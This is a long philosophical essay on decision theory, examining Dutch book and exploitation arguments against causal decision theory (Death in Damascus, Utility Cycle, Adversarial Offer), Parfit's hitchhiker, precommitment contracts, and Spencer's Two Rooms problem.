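Demski's example is Death in Damascus. While the man is choosing a city, he can pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. He is evenly torn, so he gives himself a 50% chance of survival and values the bet at 0.5 more than its price. As soon as he has chosen, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now expects to die, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies. Looking ahead does not protect him, because the second offer comes whether or not he accepted the first.

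Choosing the best equilibrium does not protect the man either, because there is only one. In it, he is undecided between the cities and sure to take the first bet. If Death cannot foresee which city he will end up choosing, the man still thinks he has a 50% chance of avoiding Death after he chooses, and he declines the second bet. But if Death can foresee it, the man is certain to lose money. Schwarz could repeat that the man performed an act without rationally choosing it, but the man would still be 0.5 worse off.

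A revised version of the argument, from October 2020, is more general. The bookmaker now makes one offer just before the decision and another during it. Take any act A that the agent might perform, and suppose that its score under EDT, E(A), is higher than its causal score, U(A). Let X be what the agent actually receives from the original problem. For a price of 2d, the bookmaker sells a ticket that pays X − U(A) if the agent does A, and is void otherwise. A negative figure means that the agent pays. The agent values the ticket as follows:

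- Before deciding: P(A) × (E(A) − U(A))
- While deciding, if he does A: U(A) − U(A) = 0
- While deciding, if he does anything else: 0

He buys the ticket if 2d is less than the first amount. While he is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for d. Whichever act he considers, the ticket now seems worthless to him, so he sells it at a loss of d. If E(A) is lower than U(A), a ticket that pays U(A) − X works the same way.

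Suppose a causalist facing Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor gives himself a 1% chance of taking one box. He thinks the million is 1.98% likely to be there, so one-boxing has a causal score of $19,800. Its EDT score is $990,000. Before deciding, he values the ticket at 0.01 × $970,200 = $9,702, so he would pay $2,000 for it. While deciding, he would sell it back for $1,000.

But an agent who knew that he would sell the ticket back at a loss would not buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer placed their extra offer before the sale of the boxes to avoid this difficulty. The bookmaker can avoid it here by borrowing a feature of the Damascus example. Instead of buying the ticket back, he can pay d to anyone who takes the opposite bet, whether or not they bought the ticket.

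The argument also requires the agent to have some chance of doing A, and the smaller that chance, the smaller the possible loss. A causalist who is certain to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is safe, because the ticket on one-boxing is worth nothing to him and the two theories agree about the value of taking both. Deliberation helps him by making him nearly certain of what he will do, but it doesn't protect the man in Damascus, because it leaves him evenly divided between his options.

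If the 1% chance is only the chance that his hand will slip, a causalist can also answer that, while deciding to take both boxes, he still thinks it 1% likely that he will take one. The ticket then keeps its value, and he refuses to sell it for $1,000. Demski replies that a decision theory should evaluate the acts themselves, and should be a good guide even for agents who do not reliably follow it.

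The most disputed assumption is independence, which requires that the bets not change how likely the agent is to perform each act, or what each act is evidence for. The ticket pays only if the agent does A, so holding it could give him a reason to do A or to avoid it. Suppose a robot slightly prefers the left path to the right, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Going right would be terrible news, because it would indicate damage, but would itself do little harm. A bookmaker might try to exploit this difference by offering a bet generous enough to make the right path attractive. But then even an undamaged robot would go right, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage, and the difference would disappear.

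Demski answers by making the bets too small to change which act is best. Ordinary Dutch book arguments also assume that a bet changes nothing else, even though people can bet on elections in which they vote. Demski concedes that even a tiny bet could matter if two acts were exactly tied, as they are for anyone still undecided after deliberating. This does not undermine the Damascus example, because the side bet is the same for both cities and so does not break the tie.

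Demski proposes that an agent's causal expectations should match its evidential ones for every act it has some chance of performing, but does not conclude that agents should follow EDT. Most causalists would still have to give up a great deal to accept this proposal. The man in Damascus could no longer think he had an even chance of survival in either city, and anyone less than certain of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would have to take only one.

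## Utility Cycle: paying to change a choice you could have made for free

The player in Psycho Insurance avoids his loss if he expects not to press. In a case Gallow calls Utility Cycle, a causalist loses money on average whatever he expects to do, so finding a better equilibrium does not help him.

An agent may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has left empty the box she expected him to take. She has put $100 in the next box in the order A, B, C, A, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one:

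| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box he takes, there is an 80% chance that she forecast it and a 10% chance that she forecast each of the others. Every box is therefore worth $0 under EDT. Under CDT, the best box depends on which ones he is inclined to take, but all three offer the same prospects.

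Now suppose that an assistant fetches the box for him, and that the predictor forecast which box the assistant would finally bring. The agent asks for A. The assistant offers to bring B instead for $60, and says that C is no longer available. Let a be the agent's probability that he will keep A. His probabilities for the forecasts are then 0.1 + 0.7a for A, 0.8 − 0.7a for B and 0.1 for C, which gives:

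- Keep A: −$100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) + $100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70
- Switch to B: $100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − $100 × 0.1 − $60 = 70a − 60

Switching is $10 better whatever a is, so he pays. B is $100 better than A if the predictor forecast A or B, and $200 worse if she forecast C. The chance that she forecast C is 10% whether he keeps A or switches, so B is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70 more than A.

If he had asked for B, he would have paid $60 to switch to C, and if he had asked for C, he would have paid $60 to switch to A. Knowing about the offer in advance does not help him, because he would pay to switch whichever box he asked for. The box he ends up with is worth $0 on average, so he loses $60 on average. If the predictor never errs, he loses exactly $60 every time.

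The predictor does not need to be very accurate. If her errors fall equally on the other two boxes, the agent will pay something to switch whenever her accuracy is above one third, the rate she would achieve by guessing. At 50%, he will pay any fee below $25.

The agent will also pay to have the boxes offered in a different order. Suppose he first decides whether to take A and, if he refuses, chooses between B and C. For $60, he can instead decide first whether to take B and, if he refuses, choose between A and C. Given only two boxes, he prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If he doesn't pay, he takes A, because he expects that if he refused it he would then choose C. If he pays, he takes B, because he expects that if he refused it he would then choose A. He therefore pays the $60 to get B instead of A, though he could have had B for free by refusing A and then choosing B.

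### Why other versions of CDT pay too

Gallow's argument needs only a weak principle, which he calls Minimal CDT. It applies when there are just two options. If one has the higher causal expected utility whichever of the two the agent chooses, he must choose it. Switching passes this test:

| What he believes he will do | Value of keeping A | Value of switching to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep A | $0 | $10 |
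| Switch to B | −$70 | −$60 |

Switching is also the only ratifiable option, so permissive and best-equilibrium CDT both require it. An agent who deliberates in Skyrms's way becomes increasingly inclined to switch, whatever his initial inclination. Gallow counts Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce among those who accept the principle, and he accepts it himself, although he rejects orthodox CDT. Causalists would find the principle hard to give up, because it also requires taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

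Tossing a coin to decide whether to switch would not help him either, because he values that less than switching for certain. Choosing at random would help him earlier, when he asks for a box, but only if the predictor could not foresee the result. All three forecasts would then be equally likely whichever box he got, so he would have no reason to pay to switch.

Schwarz considers an agent who cannot settle on a first box and stays undecided until something else settles the choice. If the predictor can foresee the result, Schwarz thinks that even indecision is unstable, so CDT neither permits nor forbids any of the three requests. But this result depends on valuing indecision at −$160, which seems to be a slip. A perfect predictor foresees that the agent will switch, so the agent ends up with an empty box and a $60 fee, which makes indecision worth −$60. For an agent evenly torn between the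 boxes, asking for any one of them is also worth −$60, so staying undecided is stable. In Adversarial Offer, Schwarz could say that the buyer lost money by doing something that CDT did not permit, but here the agent can follow his version of CDT throughout and still lose $60.

### The box that was taken away

Causalists also seem to be inconsistent in a simpler way in Utility Cycle. In a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner chooses steak over chicken, hears that there is also fish, and switches to chicken. The fish should have made no difference. In Utility Cycle, a causalist must reject A when only A and B are available, B when only B and C are, and C when only C and A are. So if he may take at least one of the boxes when all three are available, removing one of the others can make that choice impermissible.

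Gallow answers that an extra option can be relevant even to someone who does not want it. A guest whose boss offers soda or beer may choose soda to avoid looking like a drunkard. If the boss also offers whiskey, beer looks moderate, and the guest may choose that. Gallow argues that C is relevant to the choice between A and B in Utility Cycle because A is better than C and C is better than B. This gives the agent some reason to prefer A to B, and that reason disappears when the assistant removes C. He proposes that a new option is relevant if it completes a cycle of preferences like this one.

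The proposal explains why the agent's preference changes when C is removed, and it seems a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency. But as Gallow admits, it does not address the $60 loss.

### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Gallow accepts that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say he never had a chance at the million, but thinks that reply fails here, because the causalist's loss is not due to his circumstances. Someone indifferent between the last two boxes would face the same boxes, never pay to switch, and lose nothing on average. The causalist could also have asked for his final box at the start and saved $60, whatever the predictor did. Causalists make the same kind of comparison when they argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

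Gallow nevertheless defends the payment by comparing it to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each do what is best for themselves and together ruin it. On this view, an agent who cannot bind his later self is like a group of people who cannot coordinate. Each stage of the agent chooses rationally, even though the whole sequence goes badly.

The idea goes back to *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). In the paper's example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but there is no penalty for taking finitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

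Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, because a single piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. If she believes that taking a piece will not influence her later choices, she should take it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden. Planning to stop after a million pieces does not help if she can reconsider, because the next piece will still be worth taking. She can avoid the loss only if she can irrevocably commit to stopping.

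Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people like Eve may be punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They reject the suggestion that her sequence of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole sequences would give nobody a reason to make any one decision differently.

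Eve's case is a weaker precedent for Utility Cycle than it first appears, because it needs infinitely many choices and Utility Cycle needs only two. Following EDT would not help Eve either if she thinks that taking one piece is no sign of whether she will take the others, whereas in Utility Cycle an evidentialist who cannot bind himself breaks even.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues against the general principle that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves. He compares this principle to the earlier defence of CDT that relied on mixed acts, and thinks it fails for similar reasons. He also shows that adopting it would have a drawback for causalists, since it would excuse evidentialists too.

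One of his examples, taken from Arntzenius, concerns ten baseball games, in each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. An evidentialist then always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if he is going to win and loses less if he is going to lose. Over the ten games, he can expect to lose $7. A causalist ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

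An evidentialist who could commit himself before the announcements would bet on the Yankees too, so the principle excuses his loss. But it would not excuse the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made her forecast before he was born, because no commitment he made could affect the forecast. Meacham concludes that the principle would strengthen the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer, because it would remove examples that causalists use in reply.

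Whether the agent in Utility Cycle avoids paying also depends on what he can commit himself to. If he can commit to a complete plan, such as asking for B and keeping it, he will not choose a plan that involves paying. But suppose he can commit only to switching or not switching, and not to which box he asks for. If the predictor expected him to switch, she put the bill in the box he will ask for and left the next one empty. If she expected him not to switch, she left the box he will ask for empty and put $100 in the next one. In both cases, switching gains him $100 for a $60 fee, so, as Schwarz points out, he should decide to switch even before he knows which box he will ask for.

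### Two stages with one goal

Schwarz agrees with Gallow that a bad result need not mean any of the choices was irrational, but he rejects the comparison with a commons. Herders who cared only about the total good of their community would not overgraze the pasture. The agent in Utility Cycle wants to maximise his total winnings both when he asks for a box and when he considers switching, so there is no conflict of interest between the two stages.

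Sharing a goal does not always prevent such a tragedy. Arntzenius and colleagues also imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding whether Eve should take one particular piece of her apple. Each adviser cares only about Eve and knows that he cannot influence the others, so each recommends taking his piece, and together they get her expelled.

The advisers' case again depends on infinity, but Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes one that does not. An agent may take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box holding $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected him to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if she expected him to take both. Before looking inside, he must bet on whether her prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 if she was right and loses $75 if she was wrong. A bet on "wrong" wins $75 if she was wrong and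 loses $25 if she was right. If he takes one box and bets "wrong", he is certain to gain $25, and if he takes both and bets "right", he is certain to lose $15.

Suppose that the predictor is 90% accurate, and that before choosing, the agent thinks the opaque box equally likely to hold the $50 or the debt. Once he has chosen, he thinks it 90% likely that she foresaw his choice. Each entry below gives his expected total before choosing, then his expected total afterwards:

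| | Bet "right" | Bet "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | −$25, then $55 | $25, then $25 |
| Take both boxes | −$15, then −$15 | $35, then −$45 |

When he chooses between the boxes, taking both looks better whichever bet he will make, and when he bets, "right" looks better whichever boxes he took. He therefore ends up with a certain loss of $15, although at both times he would have preferred the certain gain of $25. This is a prisoner's dilemma between his earlier and later selves, who have the same goal but different beliefs. Spencer sees nothing irrational in either choice.

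The agent's beliefs also change in Utility Cycle. Before asking for a box, an agent who is evenly torn thinks the three forecasts equally likely, and on those probabilities B is no better than A. Once he has asked for A and can no longer get C, he thinks it only 10% likely that the predictor forecast C, the only forecast that would make A better than B. In an exchange with Gallow about the case, Schwarz notes that an undecided agent who finds out which box he has asked for learns something he could not have foreseen. But the agent could foresee that he would want to switch whichever box he asked for, so learning which one it was hardly justifies the fee.

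Utility Cycle also resembles Spencer's case only in part. There, the agent contributes to his loss at both stages, by taking both boxes and then by making the wrong bet for someone who has taken them. In Utility Cycle, all three requests lead to the same $60 loss, and only the later decision to pay causes it. The agent at the later stage overrules a plan he would have chosen earlier, which does not look much like a tragedy of the commons.

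Schwarz has a different explanation, which is that the set-up favours evidentialists. Suppose that the predictor never errs and that both a causalist and an evidentialist ask for A:

| | Contents of A | Contents of B | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causalist, who switches | −$100 | $0 | −$60 |
| Evidentialist, who keeps A | $0 | $100 | $0 |

The causalist loses $60 by switching but would have lost $100 by keeping A. The evidentialist breaks even but could have made $40 by switching. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor also gives evidentialists better boxes. He concedes, however, that causalists do not strictly have worse options when they ask for a box.

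Schwarz's explanation shows why paying makes sense for a causalist who has already asked for A. But if both groups ask for each box equally often, they also face each arrangement of the money equally often, which is roughly what Wells requires of a fair comparison. The groups differ only in what is inside the box they ask for, and the predictor puts the bill there because she expects the causalist to pay to get rid of it.

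### Evidentialists who pay to stay ignorant

Gallow also points out that evidentialists lose money in some sequences of choices. Wells constructs one from his coin-toss example, in which people either take a box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and the box contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. He adds a predictor, who forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box and then sets a light. If the box contains the cheque and she expects him to take the box for free, she turns the light on. If it contains the invoice and she expects him to pay for the box, she turns the light off. Otherwise she tosses another coin to decide whether the light is on or off. The agent may look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

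If the predictor never errs, an evidentialist who looks at the light values the options as follows:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, paying is a sign that the predictor expected him to pay, so the box must contain the cheque. Taking the box for free is a sign that she expected him to do so, which leaves a one-third chance of the invoice. So whatever he sees, he will pay for a box he could have for free, and lose $2,000 on average. He foresees this, so he pays $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives them both the same chances, so Wells concludes that EDT gives bad advice.

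An evidentialist could reply that he loses money only because he cannot commit to taking the box for free after looking. Wells objects that causalists cannot commit either, and an inability that both groups share cannot explain why one does worse. The same objection applies to Gallow's defence of CDT, since the evidentialists who break even in Utility Cycle are no better at committing. Gallow sees the parallel and gives up Wells's argument against EDT to keep his defence. He also accepts that anyone who likes diachronic Dutch book arguments must state them much more carefully.

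In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in all of them. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up worse off. As Weatherson explains the reply, Wells's comparison is unfair because the two agents begin with different evidence. Each knows whether he will later follow EDT or CDT, and this affects what he should do about the light.

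Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can consistently say this. One-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in front of them. If that makes a comparison unfair, evidentialists cannot cite their winnings in Newcomb's problem in their favour. A causalist could also use Ahmed's standard to dismiss the comparison in Utility Cycle, because an evidentialist who has asked for A thinks it is probably empty, while a causalist thinks it probably contains a bill.

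But this would not answer the charge of exploitation, which does not depend on how evidentialists fare. The causalist knows before he asks for a box that he will pay $60 to exchange it, and that he could have asked for the other box and paid nothing.

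## Parfit's hitchhiker: contracts and other precommitments

The agent in Utility Cycle could have saved his $60 by committing beforehand to one box and to keeping it. A precommitment is an earlier step that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the best-known example of someone who needs one. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver there stops. He has no money with him, so he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him than not paying. They both therefore know that he would break his promise, so she leaves him in the desert for the night.

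Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raise the stakes and supply numbers. The man will die without a lift, which would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. When they reach town, paying would cost him $1,000 and could not affect a rescue that had already happened, so CDT recommends refusing. In the desert he can foresee this, and he cannot honestly say that he will pay. If the driver judges honest and dishonest passengers equally well, the average results are:

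- A man who will pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- A man who will refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

An online article on the case, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, points out that the same problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. On these figures, a man who will pay does better on average than one who won't if her accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

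Suppose the man can sign an enforceable contract in the desert, with a penalty of $5,000 if he fails to pay. In town he will then prefer losing $1,000 to losing $5,000, so CDT itself will recommend paying. A driver who has read the contract doesn't need to judge from the man's face whether he will pay, and the man gets to town for $1,000. Without the contract, his expected result is −$990,000, so he would pay up to $989,000, on top of the fare, for the chance to sign. CDT can recommend this because signing would help to cause his rescue.

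EDT does no better here. A man who can see that he is in town learns nothing about his rescue by paying, so EDT also implies that he should keep the money, and the driver again leaves him behind. No one exploits him, either. The driver would have liked her $1,000, so they both lose because they can't make a contract.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In each, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after seeing that he has received the benefit. Yet some philosophers think that the hitchhiker should pay and that a person looking at two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because of how the stories are told, or because they think the hitchhiker would betray someone who saved his life if he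 didn't pay. They conclude that the intuition in favour of taking both boxes deserves little trust. A causalist could instead distrust the intuition in favour of paying, which may be a moral feeling about promises.

### Before and after the prediction

CDT also recommends precommitting in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, if the offer to do so comes early enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite earlier discussions of this by James Joyce and R. Eric Barnes. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor scans the agent's brain at noon, fills the boxes at two o'clock and lets him choose at three.

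At eleven, somebody offers the agent a contract that will make him take one box. If he signs, the scan will probably show that he will take one box, and he can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if he doesn't sign. CDT therefore recommends paying up to $979,000 for the contract.

At one o'clock, signing the same contract would only make him leave $1,000 behind. The scan is over, so signing can no longer influence what the predictor puts in the box. He would pay up to $1,000 to avoid signing, even though the opaque box will stay empty for another hour. To benefit from the contract, he must sign it before the predictor gathers her evidence, which may be well before she acts on it.

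Yudkowsky and Soares retell an argument of Yudkowsky's that compares this contract with another. In the imagined case, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal lung cancer. A causalist who likes smoking is offered one contract to take a single box in a future Newcomb problem and another never to smoke. She would gladly sign the first, because it makes the million more likely, but refuse the second, because it has no effect on the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares take the contrast to show that a predictor differs from a lesion in a way that should still matter after the prediction. But CDT already explains the contrast, since an agent can influence a prediction before it is made. Their conclusion needs the further claim that the agent should keep acting as if she had this influence after she has lost it.

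They report that some causalists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the change of advice and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational. They object that a theory which tells people to stop following it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. The causalist can answer that his reasons changed at noon because he could no longer influence the contents.

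*Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality* (Barnes 1997) classifies Newcomb's problem as a "behaviour game" and the hitchhiker's predicament as a "disposition game". A contract can help in both because it changes what the agent will do. It therefore also changes what the hitchhiker can sincerely tell a driver who is watching his face.

### The missing device

These cases strengthen the defence that Arntzenius and colleagues made for Eve and her apple. An agent who follows CDT knows when a commitment would help him and will pay for it. If he does badly because he has no way to buy one, his circumstances seem to be at fault.

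The ability to bind oneself is known to help people like Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to distort his wishes. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that it can be just as valuable to someone whose values never change and who always reasons perfectly. The hitchhiker is such a person. He wants to live and to keep his money both in the desert and in town.

The hitchhiker cannot make up for the missing contract by resolving to pay. Parfit considers the suggestion that the man could decide to keep his promise, since making that decision would be good for him. He answers that a man who knows he will not pay cannot decide to pay. Meacham makes a related point by distinguishing two senses of binding. In one, a person has an extra option that leads directly to the result of a chosen plan. In the other, he has the willpower to carry out whatever he has planned. Willpower alone does not help someone who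 keeps following CDT, because if CDT forbids the planned act when the time comes, he cannot perform it and still be following CDT. The hitchhiker needs the extra option, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* removes it by stipulating that no court would enforce his promise.

Meacham's main objection to the defence is that a problem in which the agent can bind himself is a different problem, with more options, and doing well in it does not excuse doing badly in the original. Knowing everything would also prevent many losses, but nobody would use that to excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people with limited knowledge. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without a binding device.

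This weaker principle partly excuses the hitchhiker's theory, because he would be left in the desert if he followed EDT too. He could escape only by following a less familiar rule, such as carrying out the plan he would have bound himself to. But the principle doesn't excuse the causalist who buys from the seller of boxes, since an evidentialist refuses both boxes and keeps his money without a contract or special willpower. The hitchhiker needs a contract to make his promise credible to somebody else, whereas the buyer needs one only to stop himself from buying.

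### Enforcing a contract and showing it

Even where contracts exist, many would not get the passenger to pay. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver does not want to bother taking her passenger to a small claims court. Suppose that suing him would cost her $1,500 and recover only the $1,000 fare. She would not sue, and he would know this, so the contract would add nothing to his promise. Neither his promise to pay nor her threat to sue is credible, because neither is worth carrying out once they are in town. A $5,000 penalty payable to her solves the problem, because suing would then gain her $3,500. If the courts are unreliable, the penalty must be larger. If only one debtor in ten ever has to pay, a $5,000 penalty costs him $500 on average, and he would rather risk it than pay $1,000. The penalty would have to exceed $10,000 to change his mind.

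The other party to the contract must also have no reason to release the agent. Suppose that, before the scan in Newcomb's problem, he signs a contract to pay a friend $2,000 if he takes both boxes. When the time comes to choose, he would like to take both, and the friend will get nothing if he takes one, so they would both gain if the friend cancelled the contract for $500. A predictor who foresees this will leave the opaque box empty. The agent would do better to sign with someone who never cancels contracts, or to use a machine that physically prevents him from taking the second box. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is less likely to release him, because she wants his $1,000.

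Some problems require more reliable binding than others. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with noticing that Eve's would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If she bound herself to refuse all further pieces of apple, but had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each offer, she would still be certain to take infinitely many and lose the Garden. The hitchhiker has only one payment to make. If his contract failed one time in a hundred, the driver could still expect $990 from him.

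A contract also helps only if it affects what the other person predicts. If the hitchhiker had signed one at home and could not produce it in the desert, he could still truthfully say that he would pay, and a driver with 99% accuracy would usually believe him. The contract would not help him with a driver who could not read faces. Showing her the document would work only if she could tell a real one from a forgery. Otherwise, a causalist would prefer a forgery, because it would get him to town and cost him nothing there, and a driver who knew this would trust neither. Likewise, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem judged people only by their age, CDT would not recommend paying for a contract, since signing one would not affect her prediction.

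### Binding oneself against the seller

Some precommitments help even when made after the prediction. Meacham discusses a variant of Death in Damascus, suggested by Reed Richter, in which the man is tired, thirsty and halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Each city is an hour away, night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside a city by then. As he walks towards one city, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to the other. He wanders for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He would bind himself to walk straight to either city if he could. This would not improve his chance of escaping Death, who chose a city weeks ago, but it would save him the four hours.

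The date matters differently for the buyer in Adversarial Offer. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and sells the boxes on Tuesday. Suppose a lawyer can bind the buyer to any of his three options for Tuesday: buying B1, buying B2 or refusing both.

If he sees the lawyer on Saturday, his commitment can still influence the seller's forecast. If he bound himself to buy a particular box, she would probably leave it empty, and he would lose $0.25 on average. Binding himself to refuse both boxes is worth $0 before the lawyer's fee. If he does nothing, he will pay the $0.20 on Monday. CDT therefore recommends the contract to refuse, at any price below $0.20. A penalty of more than $2 for buying a box is enough to deter him, because even a box certain to contain $3 would gain him only $2. He then declines to pay the seller on Monday, buys nothing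 on Tuesday, and loses only the lawyer's fee.

The seller's forecast makes no difference to this result. Even if she fails to foresee his refusal, or never learns of the contract, he takes nothing from either box, so their contents do not affect him. The contract would protect him just as well if he signed it on Monday.

But CDT will not recommend the contract to refuse on Monday if contracts to buy are also available. Choosing a contract is his present act, so he values each contract to buy as he would have valued the purchase itself on Tuesday. At least one of them is worth $0.50 or more to him, before the lawyer's fee, and the contract to refuse is worth nothing. So he makes the same mistake on Monday that he would have made on Tuesday. He binds himself to buy a box, and then expects to lose $0.25.

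His choice on Monday also depends on which contracts the lawyer offers. If the only contract available is one to refuse to buy a box, he compares signing it with what will happen if he does not. Without it, he expects either to buy a box on Tuesday, at an expected loss of $0.25, or to pay the seller $0.20 to avoid doing so. Both are worse than refusing for free, so he signs. The seller's own Monday offer is also a precommitment, since it removes the chance to buy a box, but she charges $0.20 for it.

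| What he can sign | What CDT recommends | Average result before the lawyer's fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Pay the seller $0.20 on Monday | −$0.20 |
| Any of the three contracts, on Saturday | Bind himself to refuse | $0 |
| Only a contract to refuse, on Monday | Bind himself to refuse | $0 |
| Any of the three contracts, on Monday | Bind himself to buy a box | −$0.25 |

The missing-device defence has trouble explaining the buyer's loss. On Monday he could have a device that would save him and still use it to guarantee the purchase, because he had other devices to choose from. A causalist can reply that he should have acted on Saturday. That helps only if he knew about the sale by then and the seller had not already gathered her evidence.

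Requiring a ratifiable choice does not help him on Monday, because none of the three contracts is ratifiable, just as none of his options on Tuesday was ratifiable.

### The price of a commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares object that precommitment takes foresight and planning and can use up resources, so people cannot rely on arranging it for each new problem. The hitchhiker would find almost any fee for a contract worth paying, but the buyer can save at most $0.20 per sale, or $0.25 if the seller makes no Monday offer. If the lawyer charges $50, the contract is worth signing only if it covers more than 250 sales with a Monday offer.

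If every sum were a thousand times larger, the buyer would save $200 by signing a $50 contract, and CDT would recommend signing. But the seller sets the sums, so she can keep each buyer's loss below the cost of a commitment and make her money by selling to many buyers. A seller who is right only 51% of the time may take just a cent from each buyer on average, which is far less than a lawyer would charge for a contract.

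A buyer could sign one general contract covering every sale by a seller who tries to predict his choice. The contract would have to identify such sales without forbidding good ones, such as those by a friendly predictor who fills the box she expects him to take. He would also have to sign it before the sellers make the predictions it is meant to guard against.

Some people who could supply a commitment device do not want the agent to have one. The hitchhiker's driver loses $1,000 if he cannot bind himself, so she has good reason to help, for example by taking his watch as security. The seller of boxes earns $0.20 from each customer who pays on Monday, or $0.25 on average from each who buys on Tuesday, but nothing from one who has bound himself to refuse. She therefore does best to make her forecast before she announces the sale, so that the customer has no chance to commit himself first.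 He can rightly complain about this, but she denied him the chance because he follows CDT, and she would have had no reason to do so if he were an evidentialist.

She could also profit by selling the buyer contracts that commit him to the wrong choice. Suppose that on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20, and also offers two contracts at $0.60 each, one binding him to buy B1 and the other B2. He currently expects at least one box to be worth at least $0.50 more than its price, so he expects to lose at most $0.10 by signing the contract for that box. He therefore signs it rather than paying $0.20 to cancel. If her Sunday forecast is 75% accurate about the box he ends up with, he loses $0.85 on average, more than four times the cancellation fee.

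## Spencer's sequential problem: following a plan

Contracts cost money and need someone to enforce them, but an agent who could make a plan and follow it would not need a contract. Spencer's Two Rooms problem is a good test of this idea, because a causalist who faces it gives up $5 that he could have secured by making two easy choices in a row.

The agent must enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 he gets $35. In Room 2 he meets the Frustrater, the predictor who lets him take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B. The boxes contain $100 between them, and the Frustrater tries to leave the box the agent chooses empty.

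Entering Room 2 and taking the envelope would give him $40 for certain. But CDT never recommends the envelope, so an agent who knows that he follows CDT knows that he will take a box, and that it will probably be empty. Suppose he thinks it 40% likely that A holds the $100, 40% likely that B does and 20% likely that each box holds $50. When one box holds everything, there is only a 20% chance that he will pick it. Entering Room 2 is then worth:

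- 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

So he chooses Room 1. If the Frustrater were nearly perfect, he would value Room 2 at close to nothing.

Spencer argues that no rational agent would have this preference. In his terms, a decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows of a particular option that would pay it, and forces a sum if the agent knows that every option would pay it. His Guaranteed Principle holds that a rational agent strictly prefers any decision that guarantees some sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so a rational agent prefers Room 2.

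The principle is based on the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. The agent would prefer a third room containing only the envelope to Room 1, because $40 is more than $35. He should like Room 2 at least as much as this third room, because Room 2 has the same envelope plus two boxes. So he should prefer Room 2 to Room 1.

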